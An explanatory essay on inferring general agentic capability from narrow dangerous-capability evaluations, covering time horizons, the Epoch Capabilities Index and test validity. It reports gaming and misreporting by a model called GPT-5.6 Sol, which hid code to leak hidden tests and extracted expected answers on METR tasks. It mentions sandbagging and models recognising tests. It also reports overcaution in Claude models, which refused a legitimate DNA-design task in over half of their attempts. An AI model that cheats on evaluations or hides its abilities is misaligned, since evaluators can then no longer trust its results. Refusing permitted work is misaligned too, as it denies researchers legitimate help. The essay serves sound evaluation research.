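# Inferring General Agentic Capability from Narrow Dangerous-Capability Results

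## The argument from a dangerous skill to general agency

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has a skill that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen or attacking a computer network. AI developers usually run these tests before they release a model, and some governments have institutes that run their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes the practice at Google DeepMind. The company builds a set of tasks that stand in for a kind of misuse, tries to get its model to score highly on them, and sets a score at which misuse would become possible. If the model scores lower, the company can argue that the model cannot do the harm and needs no special safeguards.

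When a model does well on hard virology or hacking problems, people often infer that it could do almost anything, including run a long project by itself. That may be true of a particular model, but the inference rests on several assumptions that are easy to conflate.

### Who tests, and for what

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In China, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers cyber, biological and chemical risks under a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI. Specialist groups also write tests. Major AI firms have used tasks from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) describe these tasks in full in *ABC-Bench*.

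AI companies' safety policies focus mainly on biology and cybersecurity. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Ten cover both cyberattacks and biological weapons, the latter often as part of a wider class of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Automated AI research is the other common category. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the industry's reasons. Developers work with domain experts to describe how a severe harm might come about, then look for "bottlenecks", the points at which a lack of expertise currently stops an attacker. Biology and hacking suit this method well because the possible damage is large and much of the missing expertise can be conveyed as text or code.

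A test of general ability would need a fair sample of the work people do, but developers chose these domains because skill in them could cause harm.

The tests come in a handful of formats:

- Question sets check what a model knows and how well it reasons about a short problem.
- Long-form tasks ask for a complete written product, such as a laboratory protocol, which graders then score.
- Agent tasks give the model software tools and a goal. In one ABC-Bench task the model has a command line, web search and a simulator, and must write a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. A script checks the program against fixed criteria.
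- Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which the model must complete a chain of attack steps.
- Uplift studies divide people into a group with access to a model and a group without, and compare what the two achieve.

An uplift study measures a person and a model together, and the person may do much of the planning. Agent tasks can also test planning less than their name suggests. For example, Liu and colleagues designed each of their three tasks to match one step on a longer path to harm, and the tasks together don't cover the whole path.

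### Knowledge, step skill, planning and execution

A narrow result is a score from tests in one domain, however difficult the tests are. The UK AI Security Institute uses "narrow" in this sense to describe its own suite of cyber tasks. General agentic capability is the ability to plan and carry out long, multi-step tasks across many domains with little human help. Researchers estimate it by time horizon, the length of task a model can usually finish, or less directly by combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

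A single score can fail to distinguish four abilities that lie between a dangerous skill and general agency. For an assistant moving a company's accounts to new software, knowledge is knowing how each program stores an invoice, and step skill is converting one invoice correctly. Planning is deciding what to move first and what to check before shutting down the old system. Execution is getting through four thousand invoices over several days, noticing when a batch fails, and repairing it without losing track of the rest.

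In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named the word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running total. Among models that had to answer without reasoning first, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models that reason before they answer lasted much longer, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The weakness is therefore not permanent, but a test of only the first turn would have missed it.

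Planning and carrying out a plan are also separate skills. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models write plans and act on them, then checked whether the actions followed the planned order. On a set of web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed its plan in 73% of runs when the plan was among the shortest, and in about 6% when it had more than ten steps. Departing from a plan can be sensible, so the other runs were not necessarily failures. But when the researchers routed each plan to software that enforced its structure, success on simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. The models were the same in both conditions, so much of their difficulty had been in carrying out plans. They were still poor at choosing the best kind of plan for a task, and a success rate alone would not have shown which of the two problems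 caused a given failure.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) similarly separates breaking the goal down badly from taking a wrong action under a good plan. It finds that longer tasks make both problems worse, because later steps depend on earlier ones and the chances to recover shrink.

### The argument and its four premises

With these distinctions in place, the inference from a dangerous skill to general agency looks like this:

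1. Validity: the score reflects real skill in the domain.
2. Shared cause: that skill and skills in other domains have a common source.
3. Reach: the same source also drives long-horizon planning and execution.
4. Resemblance: this model is like the models on which researchers found those relations.

Therefore the model probably has general agentic capability of about the level that its score would predict.

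A test result isn't valid if the model saw the answers in training or found a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. It also isn't valid if the model has the skill but the test doesn't bring it out. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers often do too little to check that their benchmarks are valid.

Most of the evidence for a shared cause is correlational. Two test scores correlate when models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other. The usual measure ranges from −1 (one score falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (the scores rise together exactly). A strong correlation lets you predict one score from the other among models like those in the sample, but it doesn't show why the scores are related.

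The premise is false of a model whose skill in a domain comes from something specific to that domain. For example, a developer could raise a model's virology score without improving anything else by training it heavily on virology papers or giving it a specialised biology tool. The premise would also be false in general if scores in different domains rose together only because developers happened to work on every domain at once.

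Even if the scores have a common source, it might not extend to long agentic tasks. Biology, law and chemistry scores might move together because they all draw on a large store of knowledge and sound reasoning over a page or two. That would predict little about whether a model could work through four thousand invoices. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is a small example, in which models with near-perfect skill at a single step differed greatly in how long they could keep going.

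A relation that held among general-purpose chat models may not hold for a model that doesn't resemble them, such as one with narrow training data, a new training method, or much better software around it. New models, which are the ones people most want to know about, often differ in at least one of these ways.

The argument may give only limited support to its conclusion even when all four premises look fairly good. For example, if each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. If a premise failed, the conclusion could still be true, but the score would no longer be a reason to believe it.

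A further difficulty is that findings may not support a conclusion together even when each is well supported, as Reynolds (2026) explains in detail in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly from supplied texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that does its own research. Both findings can be sound even if many of the final memos omit the deciding case, because neither study looked for omissions. Similarly, one study might find that a common factor drives scores on question sets, and another that a common factor drives performance on long software tasks. If the first factor is breadth of knowledge and the second is practice with programming tools, both studies are right, but they give no reason to infer from a model's virology score that it can work independently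 for a week.

Reynolds also warns that testing more domains does not by itself solve the problem. Good results in law, mathematics and coding could reflect general capability, but they are equally consistent with narrower explanations, such as that the tasks are short, the format is familiar, or similar items were in the model's training data. Distinguishing between these explanations requires varying the suspected condition, for example by making the tasks long.

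### Three inferences that look similar

Developers already make the opposite inference, from general capability to a dangerous skill. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer compares a new model with an older one it has judged safe, using benchmarks that correlate strongly with performance in specialised domains. If the new model is weaker on all of these benchmarks, the developer may conclude that it is no more dangerous. The Forum adds that two models can match on general tests while one is more capable in a risky domain, and that the method becomes less reliable close to a threshold of concern.

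A dangerous skill may not indicate general agency, even if every generally capable model has that skill. Suppose every model that can run a month-long project unaided also scores above 80 on a certain virology question set, because the broad training behind that ability includes the virology literature. Model A is one of these models and scores 85. Model B, a small model trained on little besides virology, also scores 85 but gets lost in any task longer than an hour. B is consistent with the rule that generally capable models are good at virology, since B isn't generally capable. But inferring general capability from skill at virology gives the right answer for A and the wrong one for B, and a score of 85 doesn't distinguish the two. How much that score should raise one's estimate of a model's general capability depends on how common models like B are.

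Inferring low general capability from a low narrow score is logically sounder than inferring high general capability from a high one. If every generally capable model scores above 80, a model that scores 50 isn't generally capable. But a score can also be low because the model refused to answer, the testers gave it poor tools, or it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also be false that every generally capable model scores high. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning certain harmful skills by removing data from its training, while leaving its harmless abilities intact. Such a model might fail every virology question and still be excellent at managing projects. Its low score would still be good evidence about its virology ability, and the "inability" argument of Shah and colleagues requires nothing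 more.

A related argument infers that a model is safe in one domain because it is safe in another. If "safe" means that the model lacks the dangerous ability, this inference needs a shared cause, just as the main argument does. There is direct evidence against the inference when "safe" means that safeguards prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found safeguards much easier to get around for requests outside biological misuse, sometimes on the same model, because companies had built some of their defences only for biology. Across the models in one public competition, general ability also accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack.

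### The cost of each error

A developer can miss a danger in two ways. It may see weak biology and cyber results, infer that the model is weak in general, and release it without checking what it does when left alone with a long task. Or it may see a strong biology result, attribute it to specialised training, and treat a model like A as if it were B. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of research aims, states that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

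The opposite error is to treat a model with a narrow dangerous skill as if it were a general agent. A developer who believes that a virology model could also run a campaign on its own may withhold or restrict it, and researchers then lose a tool that could not have done what people feared. Caution can also block legitimate work within a single domain. Liu and colleagues found that three Claude models refused in more than half of their attempts at a DNA-design task built on a standard laboratory technique. The technique has malicious uses but also a great many ordinary ones.

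Policymakers face the same choice under what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to test more models than necessary because they consider missing a capability worse than running an extra test. That is a good reason to follow a striking biology score with a long task in an unrelated domain. It doesn't settle whether to restrict the model in the meantime, because a restriction can have far greater downsides than a test.

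## How general agentic capability is defined and measured

Judging whether a model's general agentic capability is about what its virology score would predict requires a scale for general agentic capability. Researchers mainly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon roughly measures the length of tasks a model can complete and the ECI roughly measures the breadth of its abilities, but general agentic capability requires both.

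### Timing the tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure based on task length. METR chose length because AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half. Where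 METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

The model attempts each task six times inside software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so a program can grade them.

A task's length depends a good deal on who is timed doing it. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, an essay on how people measure AI, that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code. A "two-hour task" might therefore take an insider twelve minutes. METR recommends thinking of it as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, who first has to work out how everything fits together.

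METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failures, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than the estimate for any one model.

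### From success rates to a horizon

METR next fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two is the same step as going from four hours to eight.

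OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, makes a convenient historical example. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a figure from METR that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β × (log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the two logarithms is 2.454, and β comes out at about 0.57. For an eight-hour task, log₂ 137 − log₂ 480 is −1.81, and the formula gives a success rate of about 26%. The same calculation works for other lengths:

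| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A model's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57, so a model with a two-hour horizon will still finish some tasks that take a person a week.

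The 50% and 80% horizons are two points on one curve with only two parameters, so they aren't independent measurements. According to a METR piece by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, improving at long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter. In Lewis's example, editing the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passes every short task it had failed lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner.

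Reading the curve far from its middle is also risky. The formula would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at roughly half a minute, but the METR author says that nobody can fit horizons at that level without much larger and better benchmarks. A benchmark would need about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, and hardly any could be faulty. If 2% of tasks were broken, no model could score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

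The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely more difficult for the AIs. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

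### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that the model can work by itself for that long. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than a person, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed group. A 50% success rate is also often too low. The METR author points out that some work isn't worth handing over below a success rate of 98%, especially if mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

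METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. By that standard, converting four thousand invoices to a new format is a short task. Moving a company's accounts is a long task only because the batches depend on each other. A wrong setting on the first day may not cause trouble until the third, and fixing it then requires knowing what was done earlier. METR's own example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

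METR's time horizon captures task length well, but it captures generality only within technical computer work. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other domains can be many times longer or shorter. Treating the horizon as a measure of work in general is the most important misreading when inferring general capability from narrow results. Because some of METR's tasks are cybersecurity tasks, a high cyber score and a long time horizon are also partly the same evidence. Someone who uses the horizon to confirm a cyber test result should check how the model did on the non-cyber tasks.

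### The longer suite of November 2026

By early 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's tasks to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) moved to a larger suite (TH1.1) and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that already had them. The new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. But most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, and the margins of error had become very wide. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

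METR published a new task suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well on work that called for judgment. On the main measure, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information.

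That is much faster than the original paper's long-run trend of doubling every six or seven months. Horizons grow three- or fourfold a year at the older rate and about tenfold at the new one.

The faster growth may not extend beyond technical work. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and training models on them is easier because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that there may not have been the same speed-up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

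### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI designed the ECI to compare models over periods longer than the useful life of any one benchmark. Once most models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. The ECI links old and new benchmarks through models that were tested on both, so it can place two models on one scale even if they share few benchmarks.

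The method is an item-response model, which test designers also use for human exams. From a table of results it estimates both how able the candidates are and how hard the questions are. In the ECI the candidates are AI models, and each whole benchmark counts as a single question. In Lewis's notation, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ, the S-shaped curve that METR also uses, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the slope is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, a model level with it 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. If the slope is 2, the model one unit below should score only 12%. A steep benchmark therefore separates models of nearly equal capability more sharply,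 but over a narrower range.

Epoch AI fits the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. Lewis counts about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. The typical model has results on only a minority of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires results on at least four. In 2026 it moved to a Bayesian version of the method, which Barry says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026).

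ECI units are arbitrary because many sets of numbers fit the scores equally well. If you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. The predictions also stay the same if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Epoch AI must therefore fix the scale with two reference points, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean a model is 15% more capable than one at 130, and an ECI value is only meaningful when compared with another.

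A more serious assumption is that one number per model is enough. It implies that two models with the same capability have the same expected score on every benchmark, from geometry to programming. No single value of *C* could give the small model from the earlier example, which did well on virology and little else, 85% on a virology test and almost nothing on every other test. The best fit would be a low value that greatly underpredicts its virology score. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own domain. That is the right result for estimating general capability, provided the model was tested on enough benchmarks outside its specialism.

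Milder unevenness also occurs among general-purpose models. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for some domains, and a model might have a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. Its cyber index uses many benchmarks that are not in the general one, so a model can have a cyber score but no general score. In September 2026, Ai2, a developer of open models, released *BenchMIRT*, a method that audits benchmarks question by question to look for finer differences. The ECI can't show those differences because it reduces each benchmark to one score before fitting.

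The ECI also has no term for task length. The calculation treats a set of one-line questions the same way as a set of day-long software projects. The index therefore captures breadth across the available tests, but it reflects long agentic work only to the extent that its benchmarks include it.

People still convert ECI scores into METR time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. By that rule a model at 160, 10 points above GPT-5, would have four times GPT-5's horizon, or about nine hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons that others had derived from ECI scores with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion may not be the main cause of the gap, because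 work inside a company is much messier than METR's tasks. But going from benchmark scores to an ECI, from the ECI to a horizon and from the horizon to real projects relies on three separate relations, any of which could fail.

METR's November update also includes a capability index, the MCI, which has its own statistical model. The update is about abilities that matter for AI research and development, so the MCI is probably better evidence about that kind of work than about work in general. The MCI shouldn't count as an independent check on the time horizon unless it draws on different tasks.

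### Whether capability has a true scale

Lewis objects to all these measures, arguing that no measure of AI capability has true intervals. A scale has true intervals if one unit always stands for the same amount of the thing you care about. Celsius does, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. By contrast, a person who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than a person who gets 4, but it would be silly to call the first person 50% better.

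A score can show how much more capable one model is than another only if it very closely tracks what the test measures, and if that in turn very closely tracks the kind of capability you care about. A loose positive relationship is enough to rank models but not to measure the gaps between them.

Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the scale is even only because of the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rises from 27% to 50% and from 73% to 88% each count as one unit. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well and would space the models differently. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, the data determine only the order of the models. Lewis admits that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, because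 the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models.

The time horizon is measured in minutes, which are real units with a true zero, but Lewis shows the problem with treating them as units of capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that single version update would count as a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The logarithm of the horizon avoids this problem. It rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model passes, and the horizon doubles with about every 6 extra percentage points. Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people, who need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. On that view, steady progress by AI would still produce an exponential chart.

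The objection also weakens some of the apparent agreement between the two measures, which both show progress speeding up in about 2024. Lewis points out that the benchmarks in the ECI changed at around the same time, with many new ones in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning that separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite has a similar change where very short software tasks give way to longer ones. Long tasks separate models more sharply because small differences compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without error about 60% of the time, compared with about 36% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration as models moved on to the longer tasks. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The timing also fits the arrival of models that reason before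 they answer, which may have been much better than earlier models.

If only the rankings are trustworthy, they can't support claims that AI is accelerating or that one model is twice as capable as another, because those claims depend on the size of the differences between models. Counting places doesn't measure size, because a developer could climb a hundred places instead of one by splitting one large improvement into a hundred small releases.

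Inferring general capability from a narrow result doesn't require a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. A rank correlation compares only the order of models on two tests, so stretching either scale doesn't change it. If models that rank higher in virology also rank higher on long tasks, the virology score is informative. A developer can also still check whether a new model is weaker than a reference model it has already judged safe. And a time horizon remains a usable prediction about tasks of the kind METR timed, because a model can finish about half of the two-hour tasks in the suite even if two hours doesn't represent twice as much capability as one.

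Rankings can depend on which tests are included. Adding a batch of hard coding benchmarks to the ECI would favour models that are strong at coding. Models with similar scores often can't be ranked reliably. The METR author says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate error bars suggest, because models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks.

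The "level" in the argument's conclusion is therefore best read as a position relative to known models. If a new model's virology score falls between those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and all four premises hold, you could expect its horizon on METR's older suite to lie somewhere between 2 hours 17 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes. The true range is wider, because the interval for Opus 4.5 alone runs from under 2 hours to over 20.

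## Whether a test score shows what a model can do

Finding that a new model's virology score lies between those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is informative only if all three scores reflect skill in virology. This assumption, the validity premise, can fail even for a test that looks sensible.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, because they can't observe a trait like extraversion directly and have to infer it from people's answers. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence for claims about what its makers want to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes, and don't really care whether it does well on a particular mathematics benchmark.

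*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. The test should cover all the important parts of the ability, so a virology test with no questions about growing viruses would be poor. Its scores should predict later performance, and they should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability but not with scores on tests of different abilities.

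The last requirement complicates the inference from a dangerous skill to general agency. If virology scores rise and fall exactly with scores in law and chemistry, that looks like excellent evidence for a shared cause, but the pattern might arise because the virology test mostly rewards careful reading and general knowledge. In that case, a high score wouldn't show much skill in virology.

In one review, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and that figure includes articles that merely suggested their design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Such checks matter because small leads are often noise. A score of 70 out of 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points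 either way.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, so it isn't direct evidence about most dangerous-capability evaluations. Its exact percentages are also rough, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. However, the Frontier Model Forum has admitted that developers do too little to check validity, which suggests that the industry's own tests have similar problems.

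A test can be valid for one claim but not for another. AIME, a mathematics exam that many developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a good AIME score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a high score on a broad index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't guarantee good work in an actual job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

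### Errors in both directions

A score is too high if the model has already seen the questions. This is called contamination, and it may well have affected GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. Models did significantly worse when researchers gave them newly written questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues say contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Researchers keep whatever techniques improve scores on a popular benchmark, so over time the techniques come to fit that benchmark in particular. During the test, a model can also find answers that the testers left within its reach, or exploit a fault in the grading.

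A test score can also understate what a model can do, often because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, token budget and software that determine how much of a model's ability a test brings out. The token budget limits how much text the model can process and produce, so a small one may cut off a model that was on its way to a solution. A model may also refuse, as the Claude models did in many of their attempts at the DNA-design task. Sometimes a correct answer is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong or the grader required a different format. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a structured format, which can be difficult for models. A model might also underperform on purpose, although METR's *Progress Report* (2025) judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after an AI review of the model's reasoning.

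Limiting these errors takes a lot of work. According to METR, when its staff measure a model's time horizon, they first try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose the software around it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it on a separate, larger set so that this tuning doesn't inflate the result. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and use keywords and language models to flag possible cheating, which several people then review. The process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

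Kearns suggests that many imperfect tests can together give a good estimate, because their errors tend to average out. This works when the errors are independent. The average of ten virology tests will be fairly accurate even if each answer key has a few wrong answers, but it will be much too high if all ten tests leaked into the training data.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made one of METR's measurements almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, on the same suite of software tasks as earlier models. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same software setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another,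 it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

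The third estimate is about 24 times the first. By comparison, ErnestScribbler found that if the human timings were systematically off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If Sol could finish half of the tasks that take a person 11.3 hours, it would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it could finish half of the tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. If Sol's success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did, it would have a 26% chance of completing a 40-hour task under the first figure and an 83% chance under the second. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take more than 16 months, even at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

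None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody observed. Extracting hidden source code also takes some skill, though not the skill the task was meant to test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

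METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So it partly assumed that Sol was a typical new model, which is one of the things a test is supposed to show. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

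METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two careful testers could therefore get quite different horizons for the same model, even if both treat cheating the same way.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A score also stops being informative when the test is too easy. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer, although METR had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January.

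Five tasks are far too few. If a model attempts each task once and passes all five, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as low as 48%, at 95% confidence. A perfect score therefore couldn't distinguish a model with a horizon of about 16 hours from one with a horizon of several months. Adding new tasks would help more than repeating the same five, because a model often passes or fails a given task every time.

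By June, METR couldn't set an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks as a quick way to find one. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR said it would need more hard tasks to find a limit by testing alone.

Mythos 5 still sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and in a separate, more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment on these observations, on trends and earlier models, and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. This evidence is reasonable but much less precise than a horizon with an upper limit, and METR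 said a more confident assessment would need more time and information.

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but they probably won't be hard enough for long. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a suite that can measure horizons eight times as long as the best model's will be too easy within 11 months. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons as suites add longer tasks, so that readers can see whether longer tasks are harder for AIs.

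If the three best models all score 97% on a virology test whose answer key is 3% wrong, the test can't rank them. One may be far more skilled than the others, and any inference from these scores about its general capability would miss that.

### What a pass and a failure each show

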